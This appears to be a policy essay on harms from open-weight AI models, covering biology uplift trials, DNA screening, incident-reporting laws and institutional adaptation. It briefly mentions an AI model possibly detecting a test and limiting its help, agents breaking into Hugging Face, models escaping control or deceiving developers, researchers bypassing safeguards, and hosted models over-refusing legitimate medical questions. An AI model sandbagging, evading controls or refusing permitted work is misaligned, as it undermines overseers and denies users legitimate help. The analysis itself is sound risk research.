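| Reversibility | Mostly, except for stolen data and deaths | Removal doesn't undo the exposure | None for deaths |
| Self-protection | Good for organisations, poor for their customers | Almost none | Partial, through distancing and masks |

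How fast a harm spreads matters mainly in relation to how long a defence takes. Suppose ten people catch a new virus and the total doubles every week. The total reaches about 1,300 after seven weeks and about 160,000 after 14, so a seven-week delay in delivering a vaccine makes the outbreak 128 times as large. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months, the fastest on record.

Software flaws are the easiest of these harms to absorb. Repairs fell far behind discoveries in 2026, but a working fix removes the flaw from every machine that receives it. Fasano and colleagues criticised the release of GLM-5.3 but accepted that its abilities could also help defenders. The main worry is that defenders adapt more slowly than attackers. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the safety non-profit SaferAI points out that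 a ransomware gang can change tactics within a week but a hospital can't.

### Sexual images of real people

"Nudification" apps turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. The victim can prevent this only by keeping every picture of herself off the internet, and often learns of the image only after other people have seen it. The Take It Down Act, a 2025 US law, requires websites to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, but classmates or colleagues may already have saved copies.

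In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. After an outcry, xAI restricted what Grok would do with pictures of real people, which was possible only because xAI hosts the model.

The European Union's ban on nudification apps and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse took effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. Regulators can enforce the ban against companies that sell these apps, but enforcing it against someone who runs an open model at home will be much harder. The ban is too new for anyone to know how much abuse it will prevent.

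*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the science in this area as comparatively mature. The main obstacles are getting companies to agree on and adopt standards, and building safeguards that people can't easily strip out. Its priorities include removing abuse material from training data and removing nudification abilities from open models in ways that survive further training. It also calls for research on how often these harms occur and how they affect children.

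A ceiling on the harm from such images has to account for the number of people affected, because the damage to each is hard to reverse even when the damage to society as a whole seems small. A country would survive any number of these images, so a test based only on hospitals, banks and economic output would classify the harm as absorbed, though the victims might disagree.

### Can AI help a novice in the laboratory?

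An engineered pathogen does badly on most of the five tests, so it matters a lot how much AI helps someone make one. The best public evidence about beginners comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory. Of these, 77 could use the internet and leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while 76 could use only the internet. The models' filters for blocking dangerous biology questions were switched off.

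The tasks used harmless materials to model the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to keep cells alive, assemble DNA and produce a virus, with nobody to teach them. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent).

The AI group did somewhat better on parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. When the researchers pooled the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

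The models often gave wrong answers about which DNA and reagents to use, and the beginners had trouble noticing the errors. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells look like and how to handle them.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. With the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks.

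*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, suggests how large an effect would matter. It estimates risk from test results, using historical cases, expert estimates and forecasts. In its main scenario, AI raises the share of science graduates who can synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. In the Hong trial, a rough 95 per cent interval for the difference between the groups runs from 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. This is some evidence that the models of mid-2025 fell short of the GovAI scenario, but the comparison is loose because the participants were mostly undergraduates and their tasks were simpler than making influenza.

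The trial can't show how much later models would help, because participants did most of their work with older ones such as Anthropic's Opus 4, and OpenAI's GPT-5 arrived only about two weeks before the end. It also can't show how much AI helps trained biologists, who know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. Even among beginners, more practised users might have got more out of the same models, since 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis.

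The study by Hong and colleagues measured average performance, so it may understate the danger from a few unusually able people. But it may also overstate what someone working in secret could do, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and let participants practise each task separately. Someone working in secret would have to obtain everything and make all the steps work together. Hong and colleagues advise against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

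### What the developers' thresholds mean

Other studies disagree about the danger, partly because they measure different things. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) contrasts two of them. A December 2025 RAND study found that current models could guide users through technical processes needed to develop biological weapons, while a 2024 study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest found that models did not significantly improve plans for a biological attack. The Hong trial suggests that good guidance from a model doesn't guarantee success in the laboratory.

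Demonstrations can also mislead. In 2023, Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, took a dozen test tubes to a White House briefing (Hersman and Nelson, 2026). He said that an AI chatbot had helped him identify the contents, which could cause a deadly pandemic if someone assembled them properly. The warning was effective, but because Casagrande was an expert, it provided little evidence of what a beginner could do.

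Developers use thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger protection. Anthropic's lower threshold covers models that could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of biological weapon. Its higher threshold, CB-2, concerns help for experts and new kinds of weapon. *BioTIER* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.8 the protections for the lower threshold but judged the model below CB-2. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 as "High" in biology and chemistry, a level that also triggers extra safeguards.

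Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Opus 5.5 again treats the model as reaching the lower threshold. In November, the company judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in advance.

Some of these judgements depend on small differences. In one of Anthropic's trials, people wrote laboratory protocols with and without a model's help. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that Opus 4 raised their scores 1.82-fold and Opus 4.5 raised them 1.97-fold, just below the company's preset limit of 2. Opus 4.6 then seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. It may have been less capable, or it may have detected the test and limited its help. The paper concludes that no single biology test can determine the risk.

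### Open models answer, and hosted ones refuse too much

SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks. CAISI found that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did.

Anthropic added protections to Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the lower threshold. GLM-5.2, an open model without such protections, is roughly comparable to models much later than Opus 4, so it has probably passed the point at which Anthropic became cautious. But in the Hong trial, participants used Opus 4 without its filters and completed the core tasks no more often than people with only the internet. Anthropic's threshold was a precaution, and a model crossing it doesn't show that a novice can use the model to build a weapon.

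Hosted models also have gaps in their safeguards, though their developers can close them. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of general-purpose ways around the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Refusals also hinder medical work. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a post on a researcher's blog, reports that Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds to answer a legitimate question about preparing patients' samples for genetic analysis. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro answered it, and an expert gave each model's best answer 85 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for the older Opus 5. This was one question with one judge, but it shows the same problem Hugging Face had when hosted models blocked its security team.

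A better safeguard would distinguish between questions and between users. The BioTIER test has 144 harmless questions that a model should always answer, and risky ones that it should refuse to answer for the general public. The risky ones include dual-use questions that it could answer for verified researchers. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that refusal rates on the risky questions differed by more than 90 percentage points across 52 open and hosted models.

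Specialised biological tools, which predict or design proteins and genetic sequences, have even fewer safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that only 3 per cent of 375 such tools had any. Many of these tools are already free to download, and medical researchers rely on them.

### Where physical steps leave room for defence

Someone who gets advice from an AI model on making a pathogen still needs materials, equipment, a place to work and practical skill. Defenders have a chance to notice or stop the person at each point. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, ran an exercise about a fictional AI-assisted pandemic. It concluded that existing security systems were not equipped for such a threat, but that governments and companies could intervene at several points.

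Screening orders for synthetic DNA is one of the most promising safeguards. Researchers order this DNA from specialised companies, which can compare each requested sequence with a list of dangerous ones and check who the customer is. Staff review any worrying match before deciding whether to fill the order. This protects people whether the customer got the idea from a hosted model, an open one or a textbook.

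Screening of DNA orders is still incomplete. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members agree to screen, has estimated that they account for about 80 per cent of the world's commercial capacity. Attackers can choose their supplier, so this figure doesn't measure the share of them that screening would stop. Machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory also need built-in checks, because there is no order for a company to screen.

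In 2024 the US government told federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screen orders, but the rule did not cover private buyers. An executive order in May 2025 required officials to revise or replace the policy within 90 days, and they missed that deadline. There seems to be no public figure for the share of orders worldwide that companies now screen properly.

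Companies that do screen orders can miss suspicious ones. In a test reported in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sent disguised orders for parts of a historical pandemic virus to 38 suppliers, and 36 filled them. The parts were harmless as supplied, but the suppliers should have asked more questions.

AI can make screening harder, but researchers can also use it to find the weaknesses first. In a Microsoft-led project, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues found that AI design tools could alter dangerous proteins enough for screening software to miss many of them. They told the software's makers before publishing in *Science* in October 2025. After repairs, the software caught on average about 97 per cent of the altered versions most likely to work. The researchers gave the sensitive details to an independent body that shares them with approved applicants, an arrangement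 officials lacked during the H5N1 dispute.

### The vulnerable world argument

Societies have survived every technology they have invented so far, but Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" argues that they may not survive a future one. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default devastates the civilisation that discovers it.

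In Nick Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, "easy nukes", physicists discover how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and an electric current instead of uranium or plutonium. Governments could not remove glass, metal and electricity from ordinary life, and sooner or later someone would destroy a city.

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis applies to a world with three features, which Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* quotes from his paper: "limited capacity for preventive policing", limited capacity for global governance, and diverse motivations. With enough people, at least a few will want to do terrible things. If one person in 100 million would cause mass death given the means, the expected number of attackers is 0.0001 when 10,000 people have the means and one when 100 million do.

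A society can't make up for a permanent harm by coping well with other inventions, and a long run of safe inventions gives only limited reassurance that the next ones will be safe. Suppose each invention has the same unknown chance of being unsafe, and every value of that chance seemed equally likely before the first invention. After *n* safe inventions, the chance that the next *m* are all safe is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After 1,000 safe inventions, the chance of at least one unsafe invention is therefore about 9 per cent in the next 100 and about 50 per cent in the next 1,000.

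But those percentages depend heavily on the starting assumption and on what counts as one invention. Bostrom wrote that proving the hypothesis was not a primary purpose of his paper. Hanson (2018), the economist who wrote the Overcoming Bias post, doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable. New technologies also bring new defences, such as vaccines.

Anyone who wants to withhold a particular model as a possible black ball therefore needs evidence that it gives many people a destructive ability they otherwise lack, and that no defence would arrive in time. The Hong trial doesn't provide that evidence for the models of mid-2025. Advocates of withholding can fairly reply that society can't wait for a catastrophe to prove the danger, but laboratory trials and tests of screening can provide evidence sooner.

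The preventive measures Bostrom considers are also dangerous. To stop every lone attacker in a world where nuclear weapons were easy to make, the police would have to watch almost everyone almost all the time. A government could use the same surveillance against its opponents, and a world authority would have no rival to correct its mistakes. Hanson also warns against relying too much on governance.

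DNA screening is much less intrusive, because few people ever order synthetic DNA and suppliers need to check only their own customers. It works as long as a biological attack requires something defenders can control. If AI and cheap laboratory equipment removed that requirement, biological weapons would be more like easy nukes, and the argument for much harsher measures would be stronger.

### What evidence would change the assessment

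*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Stephen Casper and three co-authors, Belfer Center, October 2026) examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first one may happen. Publishing such predictions in advance makes it harder for researchers to reinterpret whatever happens as confirmation. Lambert's prediction that the world would be "more or less fine" was open to that kind of reinterpretation.

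Researchers could test the biological risk in a similar way, without waiting for an attack:

| Observation | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Beginners using late-2026 models complete far more of the Hong trial's core tasks than those using only the internet | AI now helps with practical skill, and the 2025 result is out of date |
| Trained biologists gain much more from AI than beginners do | Trials with beginners understate the danger |
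| Nearly all DNA suppliers stop disguised test orders | Defenders still control an important step |
| An attacker got help from an open model that hosted models refused to give | Releasing the weights added to the harm |
| Open models match the hosted ones in these trials for years, but attempts don't increase | Few people want to carry out such attacks, or other obstacles stop them |

The absence of a biological attack would be weak evidence by itself, since such attacks were very rare before AI. Terrorists may also use AI mainly for other purposes. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that AI's effects on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. Juelich (2026), who also co-wrote the Belfer predictions, reports in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI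 Safety to Catch Up* that the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram already uses AI in combat and daily operations.

An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should take conventional attacks about as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and hire terrorism experts. It warns that a major AI-assisted attack could lead governments to impose heavy-handed rules, including compulsory data collection and surveillance. An attack far smaller than a pandemic could therefore lead to some of the measures that make the vulnerable world argument troubling.

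## The institutions needed to respond after release

Once anyone can download a dangerous model, protection has to come from people who had no part in building it, such as regulators, software maintainers, police officers and hospital staff. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes harm as a chain of five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. Trained refusals, staged release and export controls act on the first two steps. The work left to these people, which the paper calls adaptation, takes that spread as given and acts on the remaining three.

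Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. For an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, avoidance would make attempts rarer, for example through agreements that help countries track and prosecute attackers. Defence would make an attempt less likely to succeed, for example because the grid's operator had used AI to find and repair flaws. Remedy would limit the damage from a successful attack, for example because engineers had practised restarting the grid. Punishment counts as avoidance in this framework, even though it comes after a crime, because the threat of it deters other attackers.

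A society adapts by repeating a cycle of three steps:

1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks.
2. Find possible responses and evaluate them.
3. Put the best ones into practice and measure whether they work.

Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it can keep doing this. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a post by one of the co-authors, gives road safety as a precedent. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 while the number of vehicles was still growing, thanks partly to seatbelts, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving.

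The precedents are less encouraging about speed, since societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones in hacking by only four to seven months, so a two-year cycle would produce defences against models that attackers had long since replaced. The framework also doesn't show that any particular measure works. Its examples are intended as an aid to brainstorming, with no claims about their merits.

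### Testing a model that is already public

In the United States, a small centre in the Commerce Department is responsible for assessing new models. The centre, then called CAISI, finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after Z.ai released it. Axios reported that Z.ai gave two weeks' notice before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3. An assessment that started on the day of that announcement and also took 22 days would have ended eight days after the weights came out. Testers could start sooner with early access, but a foreign developer doesn't have to give it to them.

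Because the centre can't recall a model's weights after release, its assessments of what the model does protect only people who see them and act on them. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) calls the centre "tiny" and reports that by November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) gives its new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and reports concern about its independence after its officials were asked to report informally to a White House office.

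The White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing leading models in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Hospitals can't prepare for a danger that officials have measured but not disclosed. Officials can still have good reasons to keep some test results secret, since the results may show attackers which models to use.

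### What developers must report

Tests before or just after release can't reveal everything people will do with a model, so governments also need to hear about incidents. California and New York now require some developers to report them. The main rules are in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI laws, and in New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026).

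| | New York's RAISE Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| In force | From 1 January 2027 | Since January 2026 |
| Ordinary deadline | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred, or has good reason to believe so | 15 days after the developer discovers the incident |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
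| Who receives ordinary reports | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The Office of Emergency Services |
| First annual summary of incidents | January 2028 | January 2027 |

New York's deadline is a fifth as long. It is also harder to postpone, because a developer can't wait until it is certain before reporting. Both states exempt the reports from public records laws and publish only anonymised totals. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, but it also means outside researchers will learn little about individual cases.

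The laws apply to "frontier" models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), which closely match California's, a developer must report four kinds of incident:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model escapes control and causes death or injury.
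- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.
- A catastrophe actually happens, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The kinds are expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from control.

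A criminal gang that used an open model to attack one hospital would probably fall outside all four. The gang could download the weights freely, so it would not need to steal them. It would be directing the model, so the attack would have human oversight, and the damage would probably be well below the catastrophe threshold. The break-in at Hugging Face in July would probably not have counted either. OpenAI's agents acted without a human attacker, but they injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI would have had to report the break-in only if the agents had deceived the company in the way the law describes.

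A narrow definition keeps officials from being overwhelmed by reports of minor fraud, but it also leaves them without a count of the smaller attacks that would show a trend. Open models seem most likely to cause these smaller attacks. New York could collect more information without a new statute. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) says the office may consider further reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency.

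### A foreign developer whose weights are public

New York has some legal power over foreign developers. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (Public.Law) bars developers with annual revenue above $500 million from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model, even partly in the state, without filing a disclosure statement. "Deploying" includes making a model available for others to copy, so offering the weights to New Yorkers for download could count as deployment.

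The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid fees. A year of penalties would total $365,000, or about 0.07 per cent of the revenue of a company that only just met the threshold. The state would also have to collect the money from a company that might own nothing there. A smaller developer wouldn't have to file.

Even a foreign developer that wanted to obey the reporting rules would often have nothing to report. Both deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident, but a company that has published its weights can't see what people do with them, so someone else would have to notice an attack and tell the company. A person who strips out the safeguards and shares the modified model probably has no duty to report, because they didn't train the original.

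Both states also accept reports from the public. California has an online portal, described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, where a hospital could report an attack the developer doesn't know about. But under both laws, officials must review developers' reports, while reviewing the public's is optional. The public may be the only source of reports about an open model from abroad. The states would learn more from reviewing the public's reports than from shortening developers' deadline again.

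The Future Society, a policy organisation that works on emergency preparedness, points out that "reporting is not response" and says that no federal plan governs what happens when an AI system crosses a dangerous threshold. Participants in the crisis exercises covered by RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) wanted a detailed response plan before any crisis, along with rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents and sturdier infrastructure.

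### Warning people and helping them repair

A regulator that receives a report still needs to warn the people in danger. New York's office may send reports to other government bodies, but the reporting section does not require it to warn a hospital or a software company. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests passing confidential reports between states through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would help officials outside New York, but they would still need to warn the organisations at risk.

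CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, already publicly warns about software flaws that attackers are using, as it did for GitLab in September. Private hospitals can read these warnings, but they don't have to meet the deadlines CISA sets for government agencies. Hospital staff also have to know that they use the affected software, which is difficult when a supplier has built it into a larger product.

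*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, RAND, 2026) suggests a way for the public to report AI misbehaviour, modelled on "See Something, Say Something", the US campaign for reporting suspicious activity. Jackson concedes that the public's tips about terrorism had limited accuracy and value. AI might help officials sort the reports, but a large number of mistaken reports could still hide the few useful ones.

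Defenders who receive a warning may need AI and computing power to look for flaws and signs of a break-in. The US research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H invested in protecting infrastructure before AI tools for finding flaws became widespread, which Bernardi and colleagues cite as an example of adapting early. In 2026, defenders got much of their access to the strongest models through companies' own programmes, such as Project Glasswing, and the June export order showed that a government could suddenly cut it off. A hospital that depends on such a programme needs an alternative, but a large open model is a poor one if the hospital can't afford the computers to run it.

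Repairing shared software is harder to organise, because thousands of companies may use a program that a few volunteers maintain. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, a public body, pays for work on widely used open-source software. This money reaches the people who write the fixes, but the backlog of flaws from Anthropic's open-source project shows how far repairs lag behind discoveries. Funding more searches for flaws without funding repairs would add to the backlog.

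### Finding offenders and helping victims

Police often need evidence from computers in several countries. The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty that around 80 countries have joined, commits its members to help one another obtain that evidence. Neither Russia nor China is a member, so a gang working from either country may be out of reach. Open models make investigations harder because no provider holds a log of the attacker's requests. No public figure seems to exist for how often police catch attackers who use open models. Punishment will deter few of these attackers unless it is visible and frequent.

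Victims usually can't wait for a conviction. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* suggests insurance or compensation schemes to repay at least part of their losses. Neither New York's reporting law nor California's creates a fund for victims. A possible model is the US programme that has shared the cost of terrorist attacks with insurers since 2002. Congress created it after the September 2001 attacks, when, as Jackson recalls, people worried that insurers would stop covering terrorism because they couldn't predict the losses. Insurers face similar uncertainty about AI. But the programme pays only after the government certifies an act of terrorism, so an ordinary ransomware attack wouldn't qualify.

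Compensation also needs a source of funding. Jackson notes that money would be available for traditional schemes if AI's benefits far exceeded its costs, but that governments would need a very different approach if the costs were larger. In that case, victims would need more help while there was less money to pay for it.

Restoring a service is more urgent than paying for it. US health privacy rules require hospitals to keep backups and plan for operating during an emergency, but a plan doesn't guarantee a quick recovery. Ireland's health service took about four months to restore nearly all its systems after a ransomware attack in May 2021.

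Emergency workers may also face decisions they have never practised. Firefighters know when they can cut the power to a burning building, but Jackson points out that their authority to disconnect a data centre is much less clear, even if an AI agent running there is disrupting local infrastructure. The centre may serve many customers, and its operator might take too long to work out which one is running the agent. Jackson wants data centres to be able to stop a single system without shutting down the rest, and officials to decide before an emergency who may order this.

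### One response from release to recovery

A single response would involve most of these institutions, and a delay at one would affect the others. In an invented example, two volunteers maintain Parchment, a small program that turns scanned letters into text. A supplier has built it into a hospital's records system, but nobody at the hospital has heard of the program.

| Date in 2027 | Day | What happens |
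|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 0 | A foreign developer publishes the weights of a model with strong hacking skills |
| 21 March | 20 | A researcher uses the model to find a serious flaw in Parchment and tells the volunteers privately |
| 23 March | 22 | A government institute publishes its assessment of the model |
| 20 May | 80 | The volunteers release a fix |
| 21 May | 81 | Criminals study the fix and build an exploit |
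| 24 May | 84 | The national cybersecurity agency warns that attackers are using the flaw |
| 10 June | 101 | Criminals break into the hospital and lock its records |
| 1 July | 122 | The hospital's records system is working again |
| 4 July | 125 | The supplier had planned to install the fix on this date |

The 22 days for testing come from the assessment of GLM-5.2, and the one day to build an exploit comes from the GitLab attack in September. The other delays are invented.

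The date of the break-in was partly luck, so it helps to estimate how likely a break-in was. Suppose that before the fix came out, criminals had a 0.2 per cent chance each day of finding the flaw themselves and using it on this hospital, and that their daily chance of attacking rose to 2 per cent once the exploit existed. The hospital faced the 0.2 per cent risk for 80 days and would have faced the 2 per cent risk for 44, from 21 May until the planned installation. The chance of at least one break-in was therefore 1 − e^(−(0.002 × 80 + 0.02 × 44)), or about 65 per cent.

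Cutting one delay at a time by about two-thirds gives very different results depending on the delay. The last column shows the chance of a break-in multiplied by the number of days needed to recover from one.

| Change | Chance of a break-in | Expected days without records |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 65 per cent | 14 |
| Test the model in 7 days instead of 22 | 65 per cent | 14 |
| Write the fix in 20 days instead of 60 | 62 per cent | 13 |
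| Install the fix in 15 days instead of 45 | 36 per cent | 7 |
| Restore the records in 7 days instead of 21 | 65 per cent | 5 |

Faster installation would have done the most to prevent the break-in. If the supplier had taken 15 days, the hospital would have been protected on 4 June, six days before the attack. Faster recovery would save even more days of disruption, but it can't retrieve stolen records or undo a death on the ward. A hospital that could afford only one improvement would have to decide whether it feared those harms more than a longer disruption.

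Faster testing makes no difference here because nobody changes their plans when the assessment appears. It could help a lot if the results persuaded a government to send Parchment's volunteers an engineer in March. The warning of 24 May also needed someone to act on it. If the hospital had known that it used Parchment and had switched it off that day, the chance of a break-in would have fallen to about 20 per cent, even without the fix, though staff would have had to type up letters by hand for a few weeks. To do this, the hospital needed only a list of the software inside its records system, which it could have requested from its supplier beforehand.

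The volunteers' delay looks unimportant only because, in the example, criminals are unlikely to find the flaw independently. If their daily chance of finding it before the fix were above 1.5 per cent instead of 0.2, writing the fix faster would prevent more break-ins than installing it faster. Better models for finding flaws raise that chance, so paying maintainers may become the better use of money.

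Neither state's reporting law would have prevented this attack, which probably wouldn't count as a reportable incident. If the laws did cover it and the developer heard about it the same day, New York would receive a report by 13 June and California by 25 June. If 100 similar hospitals were still exposed, criminals would break into about 21 of them in the 12 days between those deadlines. The shorter deadline could protect many of those 21 if New York's office immediately warned the hospitals and they acted on the warning.

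### Who pays for resilience

In the example, the developer gives the model away, the volunteers work unpaid and the hospital bears most of the loss. New York charges large developers for the cost of running its AI office. This at least makes the companies that profit from AI pay for supervision, but none of the money goes to maintainers or victims.

Organisations also have too little reason to protect one another. Jackson uses the term "security externality" for a weakness at one company that exposes others to harm. A company may hesitate to pay for protection if it expects to be attacked through a careless partner anyway. Insurers could help by charging careless customers more, and regulators by setting a minimum standard. Otherwise, a hospital's safety depends partly on whether its supplier will spend money that would mainly benefit the hospital.

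Jackson hopes that self-interest will persuade governments. In his model, a country that gets advanced AI late but suffers 5 per cent less damage from accidents and misuse can eventually overtake the country that got there first. In an invented example, AI brings each country $100 billion of benefits a year. The leader loses $90 billion a year to such damage, while its rival starts five years later but loses only $85.5 billion. The leader therefore gains $10 billion a year and the rival $14.5 billion, so the rival's cumulative gain catches up about 16 years after the leader began.

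The result depends on the damage being almost as large as the benefits. If the leader lost only $20 billion a year and its rival $19 billion, catching up would take 405 years. Jackson says that resilience matters more in worse futures, and these figures suggest that it would do little for national competition in good ones. A government that expects AI to go well will therefore need another reason to pay for resilience, such as protecting the people who lose out. Jackson sets aside how harms and benefits are distributed within a country, but a country can gain overall while some patients lose access to their hospital's emergency ward.

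### Plans with money and staff behind them

Jackson found that the main national AI strategies all mention risk. The US plan of 2025 would put the government at the forefront of testing leading models for dangers to national security. China's policy on spreading AI through its economy calls for risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The European Union focuses heavily on safety and risk management. But Jackson compares the text of the plans, not their budgets, so his comparison can't show which would work in an emergency.

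The American promise depends largely on the small centre without a permanent leader. In June a House committee advanced a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Even if the bill became law, Congress would have to provide the money separately. The centre has done useful tests with few resources, but the government has given it an important job without secure funding or leadership.

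New York has gone further in some ways, though only recently. Its AI office made its first full-time hire in September 2026, about three months before it was due to start enforcing the law, as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. The new deputy director had been head of compliance at an AI security company. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) adds that the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement team on 17 November. The office can charge developers for its costs, but it will still be small, and it will be checking some of the richest companies in the world.

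The federal government may also challenge state laws like New York's. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a task force to oppose state AI laws that conflict with his policy of light regulation. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a legal briefing, notes the tension between the Act and the administration's preference for a single national approach. A single federal duty to report incidents would be simpler for companies, and both states' laws allow for companies to comply by meeting an equivalent federal requirement. But if courts struck down the state laws before Congress passed a replacement, American officials would lose the limited reports they are about to receive.

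### Countries that get the model without the defences

Published weights reach every country with an internet connection on the same day. A free software fix spreads just as quickly, but the engineers to install it, working backups and money to replace damaged machines do not. Another hospital that uses Parchment, in a poorer country, might take 180 days to install a fix and 90 days to recover from a break-in. With the same daily risks as before, its chance of a break-in would be about 98 per cent, and it could expect 88 days without records instead of 14.

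The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because criminals often prefer victims who can pay a large ransom. A hospital that still keeps paper records also has less to lose. But this protection disappears as the hospital computerizes, and an attacker with a political motive may not care about the ransom.

Jackson sees some advantages for countries that adopt advanced AI later: they can learn from others' mistakes, and they have no development costs to pay off, which should make resilience comparatively affordable. This may be true of a prosperous country that chose not to develop advanced AI, but a government that can't keep its hospitals powered has no such savings to spend. Jackson's worst futures are also hardest on countries that gain little from AI, because they suffer from other countries' accidents with no benefits to offset the losses.

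International aid can help without building a complete set of institutions in every country. Repairing shared software protects every hospital that can install the fix, whoever paid for it. Once a rich country has produced tests and warnings, publishing them costs it little extra. Countries without their own testing institute lose the most when the American centre stops publishing. Local people still have to act on the tests and warnings, so aid would also need to pay for technicians, backups and practice at working without computers. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that adaptation receives 27 per cent of the money spent on climate change. There seems to be no comparable figure for AI, or for how much of the money reaches poorer countries.
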